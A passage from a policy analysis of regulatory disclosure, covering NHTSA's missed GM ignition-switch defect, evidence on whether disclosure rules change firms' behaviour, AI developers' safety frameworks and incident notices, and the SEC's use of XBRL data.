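Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after faulty Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles caused violent crashes. Under the act, carmakers send NHTSA early warning reports every quarter. These include counts of warranty claims, customer complaints, property damage claims and reports from dealers, sorted by the part of the car involved. NHTSA cannot trace a count to a particular car without asking the company. Carmakers also submit every claim that a defect killed or injured someone, and non-dealer "field reports", each of which describes a fault in an individual car. They must notify NHTSA of the service bulletins they send to dealers.

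The regulations provide 24 codes for vehicle parts and conditions, but an average car may have more than 15,000 components. A carmaker could report a faulty airbag component inside a seat under the code for airbags, seats or the electrical system. When companies asked which code to use, NHTSA's analysts left the decision to them. Some companies wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire, a practice similar to one Learner complained of in the nuclear industry. The heads of NHTSA's investigation teams told the auditors that companies sorted incidents so inconsistently that the counts were of little use.

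Four employees handled the early warning reports. They ran four statistical tests on the counts, but for the most part had not worked out what the results would look like if no car had a defect. In a hypothetical example, companies report on 500 models under 24 codes, which makes 12,000 combinations. A test that flags the most unusual 1% will flag 120 of them every quarter, even if no car has a defect. Without a baseline, the staff could not tell these false alarms from flags caused by real defects. Those who interpreted the results said they had no background in statistics. One test gave different results when they ran it again on the same data. Its developer said this should not happen, but managers did not regard it as a problem.

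NHTSA relied more on complaints that drivers sent to it directly. It received nearly 78,000 in 2014, or about 330 every working day, and one employee looked at all of them first. He had other duties for half the day, which left him roughly 44 seconds per complaint. He passed about 10% to a team of eight screeners, who could propose an investigation.

In its reply to the audit, NHTSA counted 1.6 million records of all kinds over ten years. That is about 13,500 a year for each of its 12 screeners and early warning analysts, so the agency was overloaded. But people who had time to study the Cobalt also missed its defect.

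### Five descriptions of one fault

The switch in the Cobalt and several related models turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could move it from "run" to "accessory" on the road, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. NHTSA received descriptions of the problem from 2003 onwards.

| NHTSA received | What the document described | Category |
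|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A driver's knee hit the keys of a Saturn Ion and the engine shut off, three times in all | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch |
| March 2005 | A GM employee's knee hit the key holder and a Cobalt stalled on a highway | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | A GM bulletin told dealers that the key could turn by accident and cut electrical systems | Steering |
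| May 2007 | A GM employee's knee repeatedly switched off a Pontiac Solstice | Electrical |
| June 2007 | The Wisconsin trooper linked the switch to the airbags | None of the listed parts |

NHTSA's contractors chose the categories for the first document, and GM chose the others. A search by category would have missed the pattern, but a search for "knee" or "key" might have found much of it. The trooper had searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about Cobalts switching off while someone was driving. Three mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain.

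NHTSA also pays specialists to examine selected crashes. They investigated a fatal Cobalt crash in Maryland in July 2005, in which the airbags did not deploy and the ignition switch was in the accessory position. In March 2006 NHTSA asked GM for more information. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, found no record of a response, but the inspector general's timeline shows that GM documents on the crash arrived that April. They included a lawyer's letter relaying experts' conclusion that the airbags should have deployed.

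The specialists' report on the Wisconsin crash, finished in April 2007, listed the movement of the switch as one possible reason the airbags failed. NHTSA's defects office told the auditors that its staff had not reviewed this report. That is hard to reconcile with the testimony of David Friedman, NHTSA's acting administrator, who told a hearing in April 2014 that the agency had reviewed two such reports at the time and found them inconclusive (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2015).

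### The proposal to investigate

In September 2007, NHTSA's screening staff proposed an investigation into airbags that had not opened in the Cobalt and the Ion. They cited 29 crashes, four deaths, and either 11 injuries (according to the auditors) or 25 (according to the chairman of the House hearing). Airbag warranty claims were also much higher for the Cobalt than for comparable cars, though some of these probably concerned faulty warning lights.

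A panel of managers and staff considered the proposal in November and turned it down. They did not record why, so the explanation comes from later interviews and testimony. The panel thought the airbags had stayed shut because the drivers weren't wearing seatbelts and the cars had left the road. Because airbags can injure people, manufacturers design them not to open in some minor collisions. In the crashes the specialists had examined, the car had first hit something fairly lightly. NHTSA's airbag investigator also advised against opening a case because the rate of complaints was similar to other cars' rates. Friedman described the Cobalt as "a little bit above average".

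This comparison was reasonable if the switch had nothing to do with the airbags. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that drivers of a typical model make 100 complaints a year about airbags that did not open, mostly after crashes in which the airbags were not supposed to open. A defect that adds 15 complaints hardly stands out from the usual differences between models. If staff instead count only crashes with the switch in the accessory position, a typical model might have 3 and the defective one 18. Drivers would seldom report the position of the switch, so NHTSA would have had to ask GM for data from the cars' crash recorders. It had little reason to, because its staff thought the position of the switch didn't matter.

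### Sixty seconds of reserve power

Airbags need electricity to open, and crashes often cut a car's power, so airbag systems have capacitors that store enough energy to open the bag anyway. NHTSA's staff believed that this reserve lasted up to 60 seconds. On that assumption, an ignition switch in the accessory position would not explain why an airbag failed to open.

In the GM cars, moving the switch to accessory turned off the airbag system. NHTSA acknowledged in its own review that staff had not realised this, according to the National Law Review's summary. Many other advanced airbag systems apparently did not work that way, so the staff's belief was reasonable in general but wrong for these cars.

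The mistake led the airbag investigator to misinterpret GM's file on the Wisconsin crash. When he reviewed it in November 2007, he noted that the switch had been in the accessory position, but concluded that the airbags had not deployed because of the long delay between the car's first and final impacts. He had found the crucial fact but lacked the absorptive capacity to see what it meant, so more time or a better database would not have helped him.

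In September 2014, Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published a report on NHTSA's part in the affair. Consumerist's *Report Finds NHTSA Failed To Detect GM Ignition Switch Issue* (2014) quotes the report's finding that investigators had spent a decade judging airbags by what they knew of "first generation air bag systems". The committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) adds that carmakers had introduced the newer systems in response to NHTSA's own standards. The investigators had not kept up with a change in technology that another part of their agency had required.

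The staff who handled airbag defects at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had little opportunity to learn about the technology. The lead airbag investigator could not recall attending a paid training course in the previous six to eight years, according to the Washington Examiner's *5 findings from Congress's report on safety agency*. The inspector general's auditors found that three screeners who covered airbags had no training in them. NHTSA had hired one of these screeners, who had no background in engineering or cars, to work on child seats, then reassigned the screener to airbags in 2008.

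Training might not have been enough, because GM service literature that NHTSA found after the recall appeared to confirm the 60 seconds of reserve power. An investigator who looked it up in 2007 could have been reassured. Testing a Cobalt, or asking GM directly what happens to the airbags when the switch moves, would have been safer. Friedman told the House hearing that NHTSA staff had raised their concerns with GM at a meeting, but he had no record that they asked why an airbag might not open.

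### Missed chances after 2007

NHTSA's head of enforcement, who had not been at the panel meeting, thought the proposal looked like "one we want to jump on". The panel had asked for continued monitoring of the problem, and the screener who had written the proposal took this on. That screener left in 2008, and nobody took over the monitoring.

In 2009 NHTSA commissioned its third investigation of a fatal Cobalt crash. As in the first two crashes, the airbags had not deployed and the ignition switch was in the accessory position. Two employees reviewed the findings in February 2010. One did not report them because screening was not his job, and the other was responsible for engines and speed control. House committee staff found that nobody had compared the three crash investigations.

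In 2010, new complaints led a screener to reconsider the 2007 proposal, but the complaint rate had fallen by nearly half and he dropped it. The next year, NHTSA compared 22 models with possible airbag problems. The Cobalt ranked 15th for consumer complaints, but fourth for deaths and second for injuries in the early warning reports. Those reports pointed to the Cobalt more strongly than the complaints did, though the office preferred to rely on complaints. The evidence was still ambiguous, because the ranking seems to have used the number of incidents, which is higher for popular cars.

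Some later failures came from a software problem rather than a poor understanding of airbags. In the second quarter of 2012, GM began sending most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's screening software could not read. By the end of 2013, GM had sent 13 field reports about Cobalt airbags that may have involved the switch, and staff had read one. They noticed the software problem only after the recall.

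Lack of expertise also made triage worse. The employee who screened complaints first gave low priority to engine trouble, and a car that stalls when the driver's knee touches the key sounds like engine trouble. Only someone who knew that the ignition switch also controlled the airbags would have moved the complaint up. NHTSA began requiring screeners to write down their reasons at the start of 2013. Between then and the recall, it received 926 complaints about the affected cars. The first screener forwarded 27 of them, or 3%, compared with his usual 10%. Eleven of the 27 alleged that front airbags had not opened, and the screeners who read them saw "no actionable trend" or "minimal hazard".

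NHTSA also set a high threshold for opening an investigation. About 70% of its investigations in 2011 and 2012 ended in a recall, and one manager feared that the agency would lose credibility with carmakers if too many ended without one. Some screeners stopped proposing cases that they expected managers to reject. A high threshold saves effort when staff understand a defect well, but it makes them less likely to investigate a defect that nobody can yet explain.

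### What GM did not tell NHTSA

GM knew much more than the agency. Its supplier's tests in 2001 showed that the switch turned too easily, but GM approved the switch in 2002. In 2005 GM rejected a better design that would have cost 57 cents more per car. In 2006 it approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so anyone comparing the old and new switches could have mistaken them for the same part.

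Friedman listed three things that GM should have told NHTSA: that it had changed the switch, that it had discussed the airbags' control software with suppliers, and that the switch could stop the airbags from opening. He believed any one of them would have changed how the agency approached the case. His claim is convincing for the change to the switch, since a carmaker that quietly strengthens a part probably thinks the old one was too weak. It is less convincing for the link to the airbags, because the trooper had already suggested it in a report that GM passed on. But GM had filed that report under a code meaning that none of the listed parts was involved.

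The inspector general did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything it should have. NHTSA could not easily tell, because it had never used its power to inspect carmakers' records for compliance with early warning reporting. The director of the defects office described the arrangement as an "honor system". Another manufacturer left out about 1,700 claims of death and injury. Two NHTSA employees called the company about inconsistencies in its data around the end of 2011, but NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company reported the omission itself in 2014. As the workload grew, staff also asked carmakers for supporting documents less often. The average fell from 23 requests a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014.

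GM says it did not link the switch to the airbag failures until December 2013, although it had been tracking the failures since 2007 and had assigned at least two groups of engineers to them. If that is true, even people with complete files struggled to find the answer. But in 2007 a NHTSA investigator needed only to suspect the switch and ask about it, not to prove the defect. The agency can demand information from a carmaker even before it opens an investigation, and a direct question would have made it harder for GM to keep quiet about the new part. PBS's *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says* (2014) reports that House committee staff concluded NHTSA should have discovered the defect seven years before the recall. That is possible but optimistic, since it assumes GM would have answered promptly and fully.

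### Reforms and later audits

In June 2015 NHTSA admitted that its staff had not understood the airbag technology and had failed to challenge what GM told them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. auto safety agency admits flaws, starts reforms after GM case* (2015). A second internal report called for 380 more employees and $90 million more in funding, possibly per year, according to Gardner Business Media's *NHTSA Promises Recall Process Overhaul*. Congress authorised more money for vehicle safety in the FAST Act, a transport law, according to a U.S. House of Representatives memo for a later hearing (2016).

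The inspector general made 17 recommendations that month, and NHTSA accepted all of them. They included checking whether carmakers' data were complete, working out which statistical results were significant, and training the screening staff. NHTSA said that crash specialists now attended every meeting of the panel that decides on investigations. It also described an approach in which staff consider whether a fault in one system could disable another, the question they had failed to ask about the Cobalt.

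NHTSA's record gave reason to doubt that accepting a recommendation would change much. The inspector general had made ten recommendations in 2011, after complaints about Toyotas that accelerated unexpectedly, and closed the last of them in April 2015. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) followed up on them and found that NHTSA had written the training plan it promised but had not carried it out. Safety Research & Strategies' *NHTSA Progress Slow as Safety Crises Keep Coming* quotes the auditors' broader finding that NHTSA had acted on all ten recommendations but lacked the quality control to make staff follow the new procedures.

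A further audit in July 2018 looked at how NHTSA monitors recalls. According to a passage quoted in Safety Research & Strategies' *With Rosekind Gone, NHTSA Retreats*, the agency did not verify recall completion rates, although it had the authority to do so.

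## Whether disclosure changes firms' behaviour when regulators do not read it

A filing can do some good even if no official ever reads it. When a company reports bad news, investors may sell its shares, neighbours may protest, journalists may write about it, and injured people may use the filing in court. Managers may also fix a problem to avoid reporting it. This is part of the appeal of disclosure laws. Bennear and Olmstead write in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* that the main aim of environmental disclosure programmes is to encourage better performance without a large administrative burden on the federal government.

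Researchers have tested whether disclosure changes firms' behaviour by studying American rules for factory pollution, drinking water, mines, fracking and hedge funds. Most used a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if accidents fall by 10% at companies that have to disclose them and by 4% at similar companies that don't, the researchers attribute the difference of 6 percentage points to disclosure. This works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the disclosure rule.

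### Factory pollution and share prices

A 1986 law made factories report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release each year, and EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) studied the first release of these figures in 1989. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of the release, after accounting for movements in the wider market. The more pollution a company reported, the more likely newspapers were to write about it.

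A loss of $4.1 million is only 0.4% of the value of a $1 billion company, and a lower share price does not show that anyone polluted less. Konar and Cohen provided more direct evidence in 1997, when they found that companies whose shares fell a lot went on to cut their emissions. According to *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance*, investors later rewarded electric utilities for cutting emissions but did not penalise them for increases, whereas they penalised chemical companies for increases but did not reward cuts. On that evidence, a utility's managers had little to fear from investors if they polluted more.

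Neighbours may have paid attention too. The economist Sanders found that households changed their beliefs about local pollution when the inventory gave them more data, though earlier studies had found no effect on what households did.

It is hard to establish that the Toxics Release Inventory caused the fall of about 45% in American toxic emissions that many people credit to it. Researchers cannot compare pollution before and after the inventory began because they lack earlier emissions data, as Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) point out in *Internalizing Externalities*. Other environmental rules also became stricter in those years. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* reports that, as late as 2005, most existing studies examined share prices.

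Factories may also have reported some reductions that did not occur. They often estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a manager can lower the figure by changing the estimation method. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the inventory with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match drops in the air. For lead and nitric acid, the reported numbers also had an unusual pattern of first digits, which can be a sign of inaccurate reporting.

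### Drinking water reports for customers

American water utilities had reported breaches of drinking water standards to the authorities for years before Congress made them tell their customers as well. Since 1998, every utility that supplies a community has had to write an annual report listing its violations. Utilities with up to 500 customers only have to provide the report on request. Larger ones must publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Those with at least 10,000 customers must mail it, and those with at least 100,000 must also put it online.

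In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water utilities in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Those that had to mail their reports reduced their violations by 30 to 44%. In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) studied 46,900 utilities nationwide, matching each utility that had to publish its report with a similar one that only had to provide it on request.

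Before 1998, the utilities that would have to publish averaged 0.127 health-related violations a year, or about one every eight years. Afterwards, their average fell by 0.023 while that of the matched small utilities rose by 0.016, a difference of 0.039, or about 31% of the starting level. After further adjustments, Baker and colleagues estimated a reduction of about 33%, which lasted at least four years. Mailing the report or posting it online had no consistent further effect.

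Customers probably did not force this improvement by switching suppliers, because nearly all the utilities are local monopolies. People can switch to bottled water, and *Reports of Water Quality Violations Induce Consumers to Buy Bottled Water* cites an estimate that they spend 17 to 22% more on it after news of a violation. But drinking accounts for less than a tenth of household water use, so this would barely reduce a utility's sales. Political pressure may explain the improvement, but utilities responded about equally in rich and poor counties, and in Democratic and Republican ones.

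Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that utilities learned from measuring and reporting their performance, and changed how they worked. If so, disclosure could change firms' behaviour even if nobody read it. However, the small utilities in the comparison group had to write the same report, so they should have improved as well if writing it were enough. The extra improvement at the larger utilities more plausibly came from publication, or from managers' wish to avoid embarrassment, although larger utilities may also have had more staff to act on what they learned.

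Utilities might also have improved only what customers would notice. Extra disinfectant kills bacteria, which people fear most, but it creates by-products that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues found no sign that utilities were reducing bacteria at the expense of more by-products. A utility can also time its water tests to avoid detecting a violation, and earlier research found utilities in Massachusetts doing this. Checking for it nationally would have meant searching paper records for more than 46,000 utilities, so some of the 33% could be due to the timing of tests rather than cleaner water.

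### Mine safety records that were already online

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. In response, Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, to require mine owners to include their safety records in their reports to the SEC. They must also file a separate notice within four business days if an inspector finds an imminent danger.

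The Mine Safety and Health Administration had already been publishing all of this information on its website since 2000, usually within a day of each inspection. But few people visited the site, and it listed records mine by mine, so an investor had to find all of a company's mines and add up the figures.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compares mines owned by the 151 companies that file with the SEC to mines with other owners. After the disclosure rule took effect, safety citations per inspection hour fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to the other mines. Miners also produced less per hour, which cost the companies about 0.9% of revenue. This drop in productivity makes the safety gains more believable, since real precautions usually slow work down.

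Public anger about the disaster might have affected large listed companies more than others. To check this, Christensen and colleagues looked at an earlier safety law that followed similar accidents in 2006 and applied to all mines. They found that listed companies' mines and other mines had reacted to it in the same way. Inspectors might also have recorded listed companies' serious violations as minor ones, which owners do not have to disclose, but minor citations did not increase.

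Investors did respond to the filings. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.41% when it filed a notice of imminent danger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. Investors reacted less to citations that appeared only on the government website.

The filings made investors notice the regulator's work, but they could not have replaced inspections, because the companies were disclosing what inspectors had found. The law requires at least four inspections a year of every underground mine.

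### Fracking chemicals and salt in rivers

Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals into rock to release oil and gas. Between 2010 and 2015, many states began requiring them to disclose the location, operator and chemicals of each new well, mostly on a public website called FracFocus. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon studied the effect of these rules on rivers and other surface water in 16 states, using 325,351 measurements from 2006 to 2019.

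After disclosure began, concentrations of four substances common in fracking wastewater (bromide, chloride, barium and strontium) fell by 9 to 14% in areas with fracking, compared with nearby areas without it, though bromide on its own showed no clear change. Adjusting for pollution that flows downstream into the comparison areas raises the estimate to about 17%. Pollution from a new well usually peaks three to six months after drilling starts, when the well produces a lot of wastewater, and this peak shrank by 22%. Spills also became less common. Companies drilled only slightly fewer wells, so most of the improvement came from more careful work.

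Bonetti and colleagues also have unusually good evidence of who put pressure on the companies. After disclosure began, local newspapers wrote more about fracking's environmental effects, protests became more frequent, and local anti-fracking groups gained volunteers. The water improved more in places that already had a local newspaper or an environmental group, and in places where listed companies owned more of the wells. Lawsuits probably mattered less, because it is very hard to prove which company polluted a river and courts often dismiss such cases.

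The forms covered chemicals, but the researchers measured salts in the water, so companies could not have produced this result by changing what they wrote on the forms. Companies reported using a smaller share of hazardous chemicals, but the water improved about as much where the chemicals had changed little, which suggests that managers became more careful in general.

### Hedge funds that nobody inspected

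Hedge funds often own assets with no clear market price, so their managers have some discretion over the performance they report. *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance* (Honigsberg 2019) studies what happened when the SEC required most funds to register in 2004, when a court overturned that rule in 2006, and when the SEC restored the requirement in 2011.

A registered fund files a public document called Form ADV, which covers its managers, conflicts of interest, disciplinary history and auditor. The form mostly does not require a fund to change anything. For example, a fund may be able to go without an auditor, but it has to disclose that it does not have one.

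Honigsberg checked the monthly returns that funds report to investors for two suspicious patterns, counting each as one flag. The first is too few small losses compared with small gains, which suggests that managers are reporting small losses as gains. Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous fraud, reported a loss in only 16 of 215 months. The second is unusually high returns in December, when managers' pay for the year is about to be settled. After the 2004 and 2011 rules, newly registered funds had 0.21 to 0.35 fewer flags each than one would expect from funds that had been registered all along.

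Registration usually brings inspections and compliance rules as well, which could explain the improvement. In 2011, however, the SEC exempted some smaller funds from both and required only disclosure.

| Funds around the 2011 change | Average flags before | Average flags after |
|---|---|---|
| Newly registered, disclosure only | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Newly registered, with inspections and compliance rules | 0.39 | 0.13 |
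| Already registered | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Flags fell about as much at the funds that nobody routinely inspected. Many newly registered funds had hired an auditor or switched to a better-known one, and those funds generally improved the most. Managers apparently did not want to tell the public that their fund had no auditor or an obscure one.

This is good evidence that disclosure alone can change behaviour, but weaker evidence that inspections add nothing. The closest comparison of the two kinds of newly registered fund uses those on either side of the exemption's size limit, and it is too small to rule out a moderate difference. Suspicious patterns can also arise by chance, and some managers may have learned to avoid them without becoming more honest. Misreporting seemed to rise again at funds that left the system after the 2006 court decision allowed it, but this finding disappears in a comparison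 with closely matched funds.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails because most people do not read disclosures, cannot understand many of the ones they do read, and receive far too many of them. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure looks cheap and offends few people. Their argument is strongest for disclosures meant to help ordinary people make a complicated decision, such as choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment.

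The five American rules depended much less on ordinary readers. A few journalists, fund managers or campaigners could read the filings and put pressure on a company on everyone else's behalf. The results of these rules still don't show how often disclosure works, since researchers and journals may prefer cases in which disclosure had an effect. Honigsberg notes that studies outside finance have had mixed results. A well-known one found that hygiene grades for restaurants cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%, but other researchers have since criticised it.

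Improvements that exist only on paper are a bigger problem for some of these studies than for others, depending on who measured the result.

| Disclosure | Comparison | Main result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Share prices expected without the news | Average loss of $4.1 million on the first day | The stock market |
| Water reports | Utilities that provide reports only on request | About 33% fewer health-related violations | Largely the utilities |
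| Mine safety records | Mines whose owners do not file with the SEC | 11% fewer citations, 13% fewer injuries | Inspectors for citations, largely the mines for injuries |
| Fracking disclosures | Nearby areas without fracking | 9 to 14% less salt in the water | Water monitoring programmes |
| Form ADV | Funds that were already registered | 0.21 to 0.35 fewer flags per fund | Researchers, from returns the funds reported |

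The fracking and mining studies are the most convincing because the companies did not control the main measurements. They also suggest that disclosure can reduce the harm companies cause by about a tenth, which is useful but would not be enough for a danger that a company has to eliminate.

### What is left when the filing is confidential

When a filing is confidential, investors, neighbours and journalists cannot react to it. If the regulator does not read it either, the company has three remaining reasons to behave better: it may learn something from preparing the filing, it may fear that the facts will come out later, and it may be legally liable for what it wrote or left out.

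There seems to be no good study comparing companies that file confidentially with similar companies that file nothing. The closest evidence suggests that publication matters a great deal. Water utilities had reported their violations to the authorities for years, but they improved substantially once they also had to tell the public.

The evidence from hedge funds is weaker. Since the 2011 reforms, larger registered advisers have also had to describe their investments on Form PF, which is confidential. The disclosure-only funds did not have to file it, and their flags fell about as much as those of the larger funds. But Form PF is mainly meant to identify risks to the financial system, so it may have had benefits that these flags would not show.

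Fracking in Pennsylvania could provide a more direct test. Companies there had to report their drilling chemicals to the regulator for 14 months before the public disclosure rules began. If confidential reporting is enough to make companies careful, the state's rivers should have started to improve in those months. However, 14 months in one state may provide too little data to tell.

The evidence that companies learn from preparing confidential reports is mostly anecdotal. Chemical companies told EPA that their section 8(e) findings had led them to take precautions, but these are the companies' own accounts, and many of the notices were open to the public. Companies learn most from a duty to report when it makes them run tests or collect figures they otherwise would not have.

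Disclosure can change a firm's behaviour even if the regulator never reads it, because the firm may fear later discovery. Suppose that fixing a fault costs $1 million, and that the firm would lose $50 million if people learned that it had known about the fault and done nothing. A manager who cares only about money will fix it if the chance of discovery is above 2%. A confidential filing can raise that chance, because it leaves a dated record for a court or an auditor to find. It can also weaken the deterrent, since the firm can say that it told the government and nobody objected.

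Brokers required to file Form 17-H with the SEC failed to send about a third of the reports due for one quarter, which suggests they did not much fear the SEC. When companies realise that nobody reads a confidential report, they may stop filing it, leaving the regulator without even a dated record.

Legal liability should work better where someone enforces it. Signing Form ADV under penalty of perjury may have helped keep hedge funds honest, but the form is also public, so the effect of liability can't be separated from the effect of publicity. Legal pressure can improve confidential reporting, as inspections of Italian banks did, but those inspectors were paying attention, and the reports concerned the banks' customers rather than the banks' own conduct.

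Confidentiality can still be reasonably defended, because the publicity that disciplines a company also gives it a reason to hide bad news or avoid looking for it. A company may describe an accident more frankly if the report stays confidential. But a frank report is of little use if nobody reads it, so an agency that promises confidentiality takes on a greater duty to read what it receives.

### AI safety frameworks and incident notices

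The safety frameworks that AI developers publish are rather like Form ADV, the public disclosure that US investment advisers file. Each developer describes how it governs itself, and journalists, researchers and competitors can criticise what is missing. A framework could therefore influence a developer even if no official reads it, because a manager who has to publish a testing policy may want one that outsiders will respect.

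However, hedge funds had to answer specific questions, such as who audited them, so anyone could compare the answers and notice an awkward one. If developers choose their own categories and definitions, a weak framework is harder to recognise, and a manager can improve the wording without changing what the company does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* therefore recommends that policymakers set clear standards for what developers publish.

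Outsiders can also measure little for themselves. Fracking companies could not control the salt readings in rivers, but an AI developer usually runs many of the tests it reports in a system card. It might publish a better score because the model is safer or because it chose an easier test, much as a factory could lower its reported emissions by changing how it estimated them. Independent tests would make it harder for a developer to raise its scores without making the model safer. *The California Report* calls this approach "trust but verify" and recommends outside evaluations alongside disclosure.

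Confidential incident notices, such as those that California collects, depend more on officials reading them. Having to write a notice may still make a developer investigate an incident properly, but developers that take safety seriously would probably do that anyway. The duty to report matters most for the others, which will worry mainly about whether the incident will come out some other way, for instance through an employee or a lawsuit. Whistleblower protection, which *The California Report* also recommends, makes such exposure more likely. An agency could restore some of the outside pressure by publishing notices after a delay, with sensitive details removed.

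## Whether standard machine-readable formats improve regulatory review

When regulators cannot read all the filings they receive, a common remedy is to require companies to file in a machine-readable format. Such a format has fixed, labelled fields that software can extract and compare without a person reading the text.

### What a format fixes

Suppose a company writes in its annual report that outside investors held shares worth $850 million on June 28, 2019. Another company might call the same figure its "public float" and give it in thousands of dollars in a table. People cope easily with such differences, but software often does not. XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), the format in which companies send their financial statements to the SEC, turns the sentence into an entry like this one:

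| What the format fixes | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 0001234567 | Ties the figure to one company, even if its name changes |
| Field | EntityPublicFloat | Points to a shared definition of public float |
| Value and scale | 850, in millions | Gives the amount |
| Unit | US dollars | Prevents a comparison of dollars with yen |
| Date | 2019-06-28 | Separates this year's figure from last year's |

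A standard machine-readable format also fixes the structure of the file, so software can find each part. Xu (2024), in *Do Machine-Readable Disclosures Facilitate Regulatory Scrutiny?*, used a single search expression to collect the public float of thousands of companies.

Tagging also creates new ways to make mistakes. If a company forgets to mark 850 as millions, a person reading the report still sees $850 million, but software records a public float of $850. Companies can catch some errors before filing by running free validation rules, one of which flags negative numbers in fields that can't be negative. Such rules can't detect a plausible but wrong figure, such as $850 million when the true figure is $750 million.

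### Seventeen years of XBRL

The SEC adopted its XBRL rules for company accounts in 2009. Companies started in stages, according to a letter to the commission from XBRL US, a non-profit that develops and promotes the format. At first they wrote a report for people and then tagged a separate copy for machines, so the two versions could differ. Inline XBRL, which the SEC adopted in 2018, puts the tags inside the readable document. Companies with a public float of at least $700 million had to switch from June 2019, those above $75 million a year later, and the rest in 2021. The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2026) counts 55 forms under the main disclosure provisions, of which 43 require at least some machine-readable data.

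According to Xu, errors in the tags and files made the older XBRL data harder for software to use, and Inline XBRL reduced these errors. Some persisted, and in September 2023, 14 years after the first rule, the SEC published a sample letter showing companies the comments its staff might make about their tagging.

Custom tags can also cause searches to miss companies. A company that finds no suitable standard tag can create its own, which is reasonable for an unusual item. But if 450 companies used the standard tag for the cost of closing factories and 50 created their own, a search for the highest costs would miss those 50, and the results would not show that they were missing. Companies with the most unusual businesses have the most reason to create tags, and a reviewer may particularly want to see them. One of the SEC's tools can list custom tags, so staff can at least find the companies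 that a normal search leaves out.

Tagging moves some of the work of reading from the agency to the filer, and Wagner wants filing rules to do this more often. The cost is modest for most companies. In a 2018 survey of 1,032 smaller companies, those that outsourced tagging paid a median of $2,500 a year. A survey of 139 mostly larger companies found a median of $7,500 for each quarterly report. SEC staff estimate that a company spends 53 hours of its own time on each tagged filing, while XBRL US put the figure at about 22 hours in a 2025 survey of 26 companies.

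### How SEC staff use the tags

SEC staff have built three main tools for the data. One highlights potentially high-risk figures in a company's accounts. Another compares statements across companies and shows how a footnote has changed from one report to the next. The third lists custom tags and sorts figures by scale, which helps staff spot errors like the $850 float.

With these tools, a reviewer could have searched all companies for large profits from dealings with related parties, and might have found Enron without anyone suspecting it first. The reviewer would still have had to understand the footnote and question the company about it.

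Machine-readable formats have so far most clearly improved the review of filing fees. The SEC (2024) expected that tagged fee data would let its EDGAR system check companies' calculations automatically, and by 2026 it reported that the checks had reduced the burden on staff. Companies can correct mistakes before they file, and staff often no longer need to verify the calculation by hand. Software can do this because a fee calculation has one right answer and every number needed is in a field.

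Staff in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, which reviews annual reports, use the tagged cover pages to identify, sort and compare companies. Staff who oversee investment funds search the whole industry for funds with particular holdings or risks, and can refer suspicious cases to enforcement staff. However, the SEC's reports to Congress do not state how many reviews began with such a search or what those reviews found. The *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2025) says staff used tagged data for preliminary checks on whether companies had properly compared executives' pay with performance. The list of uses published six months later omits these checks without explanation.

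Enforcement staff have used the data to bring cases. They screened the accounts of thousands of companies for signs of earnings management, the practice of adjusting accounts to report a desired profit. Thomson Reuters reported in 2024 that this screening had led to charges against six companies in four years over practices meant to make their earnings meet or beat analysts' forecasts. Beating a forecast by one cent once is unremarkable, but a company that does so repeatedly may stand out among thousands. The SEC also used tagged data in an investigation of cybersecurity disclosures, after which it charged four more companies in October 2024.

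The SEC says that such violations would otherwise have been "significantly more difficult to detect" in a timely way. That is plausible for the earnings cases, which depended on comparing many companies. But commercial databases of company accounts existed long before XBRL, and the SEC does not say how much its staff could have found with them.

### Evidence on investors and evidence on regulators

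Most research on XBRL is about whether investors benefited, and the studies the SEC cites mostly found that they did. For example, share prices came to reflect more information about individual companies, and analysts' forecasts became more accurate. In a 2019 study on the SEC's list, Kim, Li and Liu found that making information easier to process reduced the disadvantage of individual and foreign institutional investors relative to domestic institutions.

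In the first year of mandatory tagging, the gap between buying and selling prices widened around the annual reports of companies that had to tag, relative to companies that did not. This suggests that traders feared dealing with someone better informed. Large investors with their own software may have benefited first, while smaller ones had to wait for cheaper tools.

Xu tested directly whether regulators review filings better when companies use Inline XBRL, which became mandatory for larger companies first. The study compared companies that had to switch in June 2019 with smaller ones that did not yet have to, over the four quarters before and the four quarters after the change. It measured whether SEC staff sent a comment letter about each quarter's report, in a sample of 19,904 company-quarters.

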